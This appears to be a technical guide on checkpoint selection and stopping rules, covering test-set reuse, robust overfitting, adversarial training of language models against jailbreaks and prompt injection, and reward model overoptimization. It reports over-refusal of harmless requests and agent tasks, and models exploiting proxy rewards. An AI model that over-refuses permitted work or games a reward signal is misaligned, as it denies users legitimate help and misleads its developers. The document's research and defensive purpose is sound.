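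Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints, all with a true B of 10%, and the developer tests each one on a different set of 250 harmless prompts. The standard error of each result is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 250), or about 1.9 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value, so the "best" checkpoint will appear to have a B of about 6.5%, even though it will average 10% on new prompts.

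Giving every checkpoint the same prompts makes this bias smaller. If the 250 prompts look unusually innocent, every checkpoint gets a low B and the checkpoints' ranking stays the same. Only the errors that checkpoints don't share can make one look better than another. If three-quarters of the variance is shared, the remaining standard error is half as large, and the best checkpoint will appear to have a B of about 8.2%.

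How much of the error is shared depends on how similar the models are. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. They proved that such similarity reduces overfitting to a test set, and calculated that it let the same images be used to test about four times as many models. Checkpoints from one run are probably more alike than classifiers with different designs. But the shared error remains, and it can push every measured H above a floor that none of the checkpoints really meets.

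Shared prompts also make two checkpoints easier to compare, because the developer can look at the differences prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose one checkpoint refuses 25 of 250 harmless prompts and a later one refuses 20, with ten prompts refused only by the first and five only by the second. The later checkpoint's B is 2.0 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Treating the two results as unrelated would give a standard error of about 2.6 points. Either way, the evidence that the later checkpoint is better is weak.

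### Using the same test repeatedly

Testing many checkpoints on one set of prompts has a limited effect on the accuracy of the results if the developer fixes the list of checkpoints in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound for this case. For 20 checkpoints, about 8,400 prompts are enough to put every measured rate within 2 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. For 200 checkpoints, about 11,200 prompts are enough, only a third more.

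The danger grows when test results influence what the developer does next. They might see that B is too high, change the training data, train again and test on the same prompts again. After several rounds, the training data will partly reflect the quirks of that test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a held-out set can inflate scores. They used random labels, which no classifier can predict more than 50% of the time on new data. A classifier built from 500 variables, chosen with the help of a held-out set of 10,000 examples, scored over 63% on that same set. They also count checking a stopping condition as reuse. Retraining in response to the results is much riskier than using a stopping rule alone, which is a mild case because the checkpoints would be the same whatever the test showed.

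The reusable holdout limits how much each test reveals about the held-out set. A program compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score. If not, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Dwork and colleagues proved that the answers stay accurate even if the number of tests grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the models overfit.

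The guarantee needs far more data than a safety test can provide. With the theorem's constants, keeping 20 answers within 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, takes about 4.5 million held-out examples, even if none of the models overfits. The paper's own experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

A second method from Dwork and colleagues is easier to copy. A separate team runs the tests, tells the trainers only whether each checkpoint passed, and stops answering after the first pass. The trainers learn little about the prompts from a string of failures. By Dwork and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the twentieth checkpoint passes wrongly is at most 21 times what it would be on a fresh test set. If the chance on a fresh set is 0.1%, the twentieth checkpoint's chance is at most about 2%.

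Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which people submit many models to a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new best score only if it beats the old best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. They proved that with k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard that shows every score can be wrong by the order of √(k / n). An attacker can cause an error that large by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score better than chance and combining them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

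For practical use, Blum and Hardt set the margin at one standard error of the prompt-by-prompt difference. The later checkpoint in the example above would narrowly qualify as a new best, since its lead of 2.0 points exceeds the standard error of 1.5. One standard error is a lenient test, and a developer who wants to avoid switching checkpoints because of noise could require two.

Honest users seem to do much less damage than an attacker. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed. They suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best already act much like the Ladder. Developers can get some of the same protection by recording every use of a test set and replacing the set after a few rounds of retraining.

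### Confirming the choice

The developer then tests the chosen checkpoint on the final set described earlier. Its B will probably be higher than in the earlier tests, because part of its lead over the other checkpoints was luck. The developer should expect this and set the passing mark for the final test in advance, to avoid explaining away a disappointing result.

Sometimes several checkpoints are worth a final test. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) developed a method for testing candidates against several limits at once. They used it to choose settings that make language models run faster, but it works for any list of candidates. The developer divides the held-out data in two and uses the first part to drop every candidate that another one beats on all measures. The developer then tests the rest in order on the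 second part, starting with the one most likely to meet all the limits.

The developer runs the final tests on the second part of the data, taking the candidates in that order and stopping at the first one not shown to meet every limit. Among those that passed, the developer keeps the one with the lowest B. If the first candidate fails, the method selects nothing.

The fixed order makes the tests more sensitive. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing any checkpoint that breaks a limit. To test 20 checkpoints in no particular order, the developer would have to divide that 5% among them and test each at the 0.25% level. With a fixed order and a stop at the first failure, the developer can test each at the full 5% level.

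Repeating the run with new seeds shows whether the training recipe and the stopping rule work reliably, which the final test can't show because it covers only one saved checkpoint. This matters if the developer plans to retrain the model later or use the recipe on another one. In the runs by Zbib and colleagues, for example, one of the five models met the 90% floor with only two of three seeds.

The developer should apply the whole rule again to each new run, rather than take the checkpoint from the same step, since the best step may differ between runs. Three successes are encouraging but not strong evidence that a recipe is reliable, because a recipe that works only half the time will succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight.

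## When to stop adversarial training

The last checkpoint of an adversarial training run can be much worse than an earlier one. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have tracked resistance to attack over whole training runs. For language models, the harms measured so far are mostly refusing harmless prompts and losing other skills, and most published comparisons cover only finished models.

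### The inner attack and the outer update

A classifier can recognize a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training uses images altered in this way as training examples. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the goal as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

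Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its correct label, δ for a change to the image, and ℓ for the loss, which is high when the network's answer is wrong. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

The change must stay within a limit ε. Under an ℓ∞ (l-infinity) limit, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which is often 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An ℓ2 limit applies to the whole image, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

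Finding the very worst change is too hard, so Rice and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a small random change and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇ℓ), −ε, +ε).

The gradient ∇ℓ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Each step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any change from the original that exceeds the limit. With α at 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, an upward step would take a pixel value from 7/255 to 9/255 above the original, and clipping would return it to 8/255.

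After ten such steps, the outer update begins. The network classifies the altered images, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the correct labels. The attack then starts again on the next batch of images, because changes that caused errors with the old weights may not cause errors with the new ones.

### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epochs 100 and 150. They measured robust error, the share of images that the network gets wrong under attack. Robust error on the test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. This is called robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues found it in every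 image collection they tried.

| Images | Limit on the attack | Best robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
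| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet runs continued the training of models that another group had released. The figures for the end of training are averages over the last five epochs. In the ImageNet run with the ℓ∞ limit, results across those five epochs had a spread of about 9 points, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

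The finding also changed the meaning of earlier results. TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on attacked ones, owed its apparent advance over plain PGD training to where training stopped. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%. With the same network design and attack, the best checkpoint from plain PGD training had an error of 42.3%. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%.

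Their own version of the PGD attack was slightly stronger and raised the errors of the TRADES and PGD models to 45.0% and 43.2%. A difference of a point or two between published results may therefore come from the attack rather than the model.

Because the best checkpoint came just after a cut in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lowered the rate more gradually. The error curves became smoother but still turned upwards, and none of these schedules reached as low an error as the one with abrupt cuts. With abrupt cuts, a patience rule could end the run during the long stretch before the first cut and miss the best checkpoint. The developer can avoid this by applying the rule only after the first cut and testing often in the epochs that follow.

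Rice and colleagues picked the "best" checkpoints in the table by their scores on the test set, so part of each low error could be luck. To check, they held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the one that scored best on the test set. Such luck therefore explains very little of an 8-point rise.

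An error rate near 47% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the checkpoints probably shared much of that sampling error because they were all tested on the same images.

### Why other remedies did not replace early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested standard remedies for overfitting on the same small network, tuning each one to work as well as it could.

| Remedy | Robust test error at the best checkpoint | Robust test error at the end |
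|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hides part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Rice and colleagues tried to prevent robust overfitting with weight penalties, cutout and mixup, but none of these gave a lower error at the end of training than the 46.9% from early stopping alone. When they made these methods strong enough to prevent the overfitting, the network learned too little. Larger networks were more robust overall, but at every size the last checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one.

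When the extra images were used, robust error jumped up and down from epoch to epoch instead of climbing steadily. The spread was about 4 points at the end, so the robustness of the last checkpoint depended partly on chance. Combining the extra images with early stopping gave a robust error of 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone, although that figure again came from the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

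### What causes robust overfitting

One possible cause is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which learning a robust classifier takes far more labelled examples than learning an ordinary one, even with very simple data. The experiment with 500,000 extra images supports this. A shortage explains why a network does much better on attacked training images than on new ones, but not why the error on new images goes up.

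Memorization could explain the rise. An attack can make some training images look more like another class than their own. Late in a run, the network may memorize these images individually, which distorts its decisions about similar images. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is worse when the attack can change pixel values more, and is relatively mild at a limit of 2/255. This fits the memorization explanation if stronger attacks leave more images that can only be memorized. But it also fits a shortage of data, because stronger attacks make the whole task harder. Experiments that change how training treats the images suspected of being memorized are better evidence, and *Does Order Matter* cites work that reduced robust overfitting this way.

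A third line of research looks at how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. A solution is called sharp if the loss rises steeply and flat if it hardly rises. Flat solutions are thought to carry over better to new images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites several experimental studies that point to sharpness and memorization as key factors. Methods that favour flat solutions reduce robust overfitting, but this doesn't prove that sharpness causes it, since almost anything that stops a network from fitting its training set closely might help.

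These ideas are compatible, and each has led to a remedy. Weight perturbation shifts both the weights and the images in damaging directions during training, which favours flat solutions. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights from recent steps. Other researchers enlarge the training set with altered copies of its images or with images from generative models.

The remedies have reduced robust overfitting but not eliminated it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still describes the late drop in robustness as a central failure of adversarial training, and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly help. A developer who uses any of these methods should still save checkpoints and compare them on held-out images, even with a very large training set, where the best checkpoint may come late.

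### Why language models can learn to refuse everything

For a language model, the inner step looks for a version of a harmful prompt that makes a harmful answer likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse that prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) writes the objective as an adversarial loss on these prompts plus a utility loss on ordinary ones.

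Language models need the utility loss because a model that gives the same refusal to every prompt has an almost perfect adversarial loss. One refusal is a correct answer to every harmful prompt, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer throughout. Image classifiers don't need the utility loss, because photographs have different correct labels and a network that gives them all the same label has a high loss.

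The experiments below involve three kinds of adversarial training. R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, attacks the model with altered text. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues use, instead alters the numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model. Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also alters the model's internal activity at deeper layers.

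The adversarial loss has one term that rewards the model for making the safe answer more likely and another that rewards it for making the harmful answer less likely. The second term is the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, so it has no minimum. Cutting that probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, although it barely changes the model's behaviour. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the model has become safe on a prompt.

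Xhonneux and colleagues found that this part of the loss dominated training, and that models trained too far on it stopped answering harmless requests. They set a cut-off for each part of the loss, beyond which further progress counts for very little, so the cut-offs act like a stopping rule for single examples. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues removed the cut-offs in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) and found that robustness improved. However, they also added a penalty for moving away from the starting model's answers to ordinary prompts, which may have partly served the same purpose.

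### How often the trained models refuse harmless prompts

To measure this side effect, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless prompts in the same commanding style as the harmful training prompts, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had learned to react to the style. Its refusals of harmful requests depended on phrasing in the same way.

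A standard test of general ability did not reveal the problem. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly more than a comparable model without adversarial training. The usual version of MMLU leaves out the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions. One of their own models, which had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless prompts, refused 217. Developers should therefore test checkpoints in the format in which people will use the model, and with more than one set of harmless prompts.

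The harm from adversarial training varies greatly between models and methods. In the table, CAT is the main method of Xhonneux and colleagues, and CAPO is their variant based on preference training.

| Model and training | Harmless prompts answered before | Harmless prompts answered after | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 97.5% | 65% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 97.5% | 90% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
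| Gemma 2B, CAT | 100% | 100% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 100% | 100% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 97.5% | 95% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, R2D2 | 97.6% | 93.8% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, continuous | 97.6% | 94.4% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, continuous and latent | 97.6% | 96.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |

With only 40 prompts, each answer changes the score by 2.5 points, so the small differences mean little. The fall to 65% is far too large to be chance. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds, and their three methods scored too close together to rank. They also trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful prompts without any attacks, and it then answered 93.6% of harmless ones. Adding attacks to the training did not visibly lower that rate for Llama 2.

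The two results for R2D2, 42.5% and 93.8%, are hard to compare. They come from different starting models and prompts, and Xhonneux and colleagues read the answers themselves while Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusal phrases.

More recent methods still have side effects on some tests. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a second model that learned to rewrite harmful prompts. The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but it refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts than before, mainly those involving fiction or role-play. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports fewer successful attacks than with earlier defences, but some over-refusal remains.

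### Whether robustness peaks and then falls

These refusal figures don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better. Xhonneux and colleagues don't plot robustness or refusals over training steps, and Sheshadri and colleagues' main results compare finished models.

The closest thing to a curve of results against training length comes from *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), and it has only two points after the start. *RAISED* studied defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The researchers trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano with an existing defence, SecAlign++, for 313 steps and for 625.

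| Test | Before training | 313 steps | 625 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDyn | 17.6% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 49.5% | 48.3% | 42.8% |
| Mathematics, Minerva | 76.5% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Coding, MBPP | 67.8% | 64.6% | 13.4% |
| Coding, HumanEval | 87.2% | 86.0% | 86.8% |

Robustness was still improving at 625 steps, so a rule based only on successful attacks would have selected the later checkpoint and lost most of the MBPP score. The score on the other coding test barely changed, which suggests that the model may have started answering MBPP questions in the wrong format rather than lost programming ability. Reading some of the failed answers would show whether this is what happened. On two other models, Gemma and Qwen, the extra steps mainly reduced other abilities, with little or no gain in robustness.

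SecAlign++ trains on injections prepared in advance, so it isn't adversarial training in the strict min-max sense. The tests also used attacks fixed in advance, which can make a model look safer than it is. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) notes that an earlier model in the same family let through fewer than 10% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of the strongest attacks that adapt to the model. The table doesn't show whether resistance to adaptive attacks also improved between 313 and 625 steps.

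The defence caused a kind of over-refusal that a test of harmless questions would miss. When asked to change a password, the original Gemma model fetched the verification code from the user's inbox and finished the job, as the user had authorized. A defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues chose seven tasks to illustrate the problem. The original model finished all of them, and the SecAlign++ model finished three. The examples don't show how common the problem is, but developers of agents should include such tasks in their tests.

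Evidence suggests that resistance to some unfamiliar attacks can fall during adversarial training. In the *CHASE* experiments, the average harm score across five unfamiliar attacks dropped by 43.2%, but the score for translated prompts on one test set rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures compare only the starting and finished models, so they don't show whether robustness first rose and then fell, as it does in image classifiers.

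Adversarial training of language models may also end too early for the effect to appear. Xhonneux and colleagues trained for 2 to 20 epochs, whereas the CIFAR-10 run continued for more than 150. They also trained only a small set of added weights, which may limit memorization. The lack of a visible peak is therefore weak evidence that longer runs would be safe.

### Attack strength and narrow training data

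The strength of the inner attack matters as well as the length of the run. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying the limit on the attack's strength and one setting of the loss. Models trained with larger limits were more robust but scored lower on MMLU. The results ranged from highly robust models with no remaining ability on MMLU to models that scored slightly higher than the original but were less robust. A developer who changes the attack strength should choose a checkpoint afresh, as for any new run.

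Training on strong attacks doesn't always damage a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on much stronger attacks than those used for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. They also changed the loss so that it no longer pulled the model towards the undefended model's behaviour on attacked inputs. An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and nine tests of other abilities showed no noticeable loss.

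Narrow training data can also leave a model weak at every checkpoint. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarially trained language models fail on simple rewordings and translations because the training prompts cover too little of what people might write. They used a generative model to produce 1,600 varied harmful prompts, much as vision researchers add generated images, and their models were considerably more robust than those trained on fixed sets. If all the checkpoints fail on the same kind of rewording, stopping at a different step is unlikely to help.

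### Testing enough checkpoints

One reason the curves are missing is that training and testing can take a lot of computing time. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one weight update on a single processor took 26 minutes with R2D2 and about 3 seconds with their own method. Searching for text attacks is also slow during testing, and they limited their main robustness tests to 40 harmful requests.

A faster test can narrow the choice of checkpoint. Hu and colleagues used quick approximate tests to decide which models to evaluate fully. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under their fast continuous attack and its loss under a slow text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models, so a developer should check that it holds on a few checkpoints before relying on it.

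Training also uses the fast attack, so a model can keep improving against it while getting worse against others. Against the R2D2 model, attacks of the type used in its training succeeded on none of the 40 test requests, but a different type succeeded on 40% of them according to the paper's text and 60% according to its table. The developer should therefore run the slow attacks that training doesn't use on several checkpoints from across the run, including some that rank low on the fast test, and apply the limits on refusals and other abilities to all of these checkpoints.

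## When to stop training against a reward model

Researchers have measured overoptimization over whole training runs, but they have rarely done the same for adversarial training of language models. The overoptimization results show the usual shape of the curve and what moves its peak, though not a step count or KL divergence at which every run should stop.

### A gold model in place of people

Finding the peak requires judging answers from many points in many runs, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward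 models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They then raised the proxy reward in two ways and measured how the gold reward changed. The first was reinforcement learning, mostly on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The second was best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the language model further. The model generates n answers to a prompt, and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing n has much the same effect as a longer reinforcement learning run.

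One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole above the right answer, which shows that it only approximates human judgement. The experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so they don't show how well the gold model matches what people want.

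### Where gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A small change to a model alters its reward roughly in proportion to the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the change. Taking the square root therefore makes the early part of the curve roughly straight. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had already reported a nearly linear relationship between d and the proxy reward.

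Gold reward bends away from that line. With the starting model's average set to 0, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit it well:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here a describes the initial gain in reward, and b describes how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. The values of a and b depend on the combination of method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several, and it probably fails close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

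The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b. Setting this to zero gives ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

and the gold reward there is b × d.

In an invented reinforcement learning run with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, where d = exp(1.5) = 4.48 and the KL divergence is about 20. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If this run peaks at step 1,000, the formula gives the following.

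| Step | d | KL divergence | Gold reward | Share of the peak reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.24 | 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 710 | 3.17 | 10 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 1,410 | 6.34 | 40 | 1.66 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 8.96 | 80 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 2,720 | 12.18 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is the same for any positive a and b. Stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the possible gain, while running for twice as many steps as ideal loses 39%. Earlier checkpoints are therefore safer when several score about equally well on a held-out judge.

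A developer could estimate a and b from a few early checkpoints and use them to predict the peak, but the exponential magnifies errors in a/b. If the true ratio is 2.5, an estimate 10% too low puts the peak at a KL divergence of 12, and one 10% too high puts it at 33. Stopping at either point would lose only 3% or 4% of the peak reward, because the curve is flat near the top. If the run follows the formula, the estimate is good enough for deciding where to save and test checkpoints.

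### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allow more training before the gold reward falls. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With a lower b, the gold reward peaks later and higher. In the invented example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 41 and raises the gold reward there from 1.79 to 2.24. A stopping point that worked with one reward model is therefore a poor guide for another.

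More preference data also helps. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward considerably, while training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to it.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the language model being trained had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from training because it started out better. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

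KL limits don't carry over from one optimization method to another. Reinforcement learning reached and passed the peak at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

Gao and colleagues also considered why gold reward falls at all. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real, and the gold reward would keep rising. The gold reward most likely falls because the language model has begun to write answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length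 has stopped improving the answers. Answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data are therefore a warning that the gold reward may fall.

### A KL penalty compared with early stopping

Training with a KL penalty still requires choosing a stopping point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with larger penalties settled at lower KL divergences, but at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty.

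At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. A developer who looked only at the proxy would wrongly conclude that the penalty had produced a better model.

A reader raised this difference in a comment on leogao's post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which summarizes the paper. The reader argued that if the proxy scores differ, the two routes must produce different models that happen to get similar gold scores. The reader also expected the equivalence to fail for a large, well-trained proxy, because such a proxy would closely match the gold model and a higher proxy reward should then bring a higher gold reward. The reply was only a guess that runs with a penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that those extra steps "do something weird". Another reader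 asked how far apart the two kinds of model were, but the researchers didn't have that measurement.

The objection matters for safety because two models with the same average reward may refuse different requests or resist different attacks. A developer with both kinds of checkpoint should run the full set of safety tests on each.

The equivalence is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. In the discussion of the post, they added that they had seen it in other environments but not with some other settings, and that they were less confident in it than in their other results.

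If the equivalence does hold, early stopping takes less compute to tune than a penalty. One run without a penalty passes through every point on the curve, and the developer can test its saved checkpoints, whereas finding the best penalty takes a separate run for each value. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 per unit of KL divergence, which subtracts at most 0.1 points of reward at a KL divergence of 100, and suggested that it might be unnecessary. With a penalty that weak, the developer has to rely mostly on the choice of checkpoint to avoid training too far.

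### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, yet the quality of models trained with it also peaks and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how close the model must stay to its starting point. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset.

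Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When training could change the model a lot, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only 25% of the first epoch. A developer who saves one checkpoint per epoch would miss that peak. The models may have peaked even earlier, since the study compared only a few checkpoints per epoch. It therefore makes sense to save checkpoints most often at the start.

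The usual training statistics were not useful warning signs. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a checkpoint's win rate and either its training loss or its accuracy at telling the better answer from the worse one in the preference data. With IPO, win rate seemed weakly linked to accuracy, but the link disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

They attribute the decline to how little the preference data determines. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever the model gives A and B equal probability. It can do this by giving each 50%, or by putting all its probability on C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift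 probability to unjudged answers without raising the loss.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. This is probably because the language model in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a larger language model helps in the same way as a larger proxy.

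Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve more than they support this particular formula.

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise and fall in quality in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Its method skips a training pair once the model favours the better answer by more than a set margin, similar to the cut-offs used in adversarial training. As the margin was raised from 0 to 1, win rates improved and then declined. The paper also found that the average margin during training could replace KL divergence in the formula. Tracking this average takes fewer computing resources because it doesn't require the starting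 model, but the developer still needs an outside judge to find the value at which quality peaks. The experiment compared runs with different settings, so it doesn't show when any single run should have stopped.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Another response to overoptimization is to update the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for five weeks. They collected human comparisons of answers from their latest models, added them to the earlier data, and trained a new reward model and language model. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the model whose data included the newer comparisons.

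Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the gold reward. In the invented example, with d = 4.48, a second round adds 1.24, a third adds another 0.73 and a fourth another 0.52. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that each round starts where the last one stopped.

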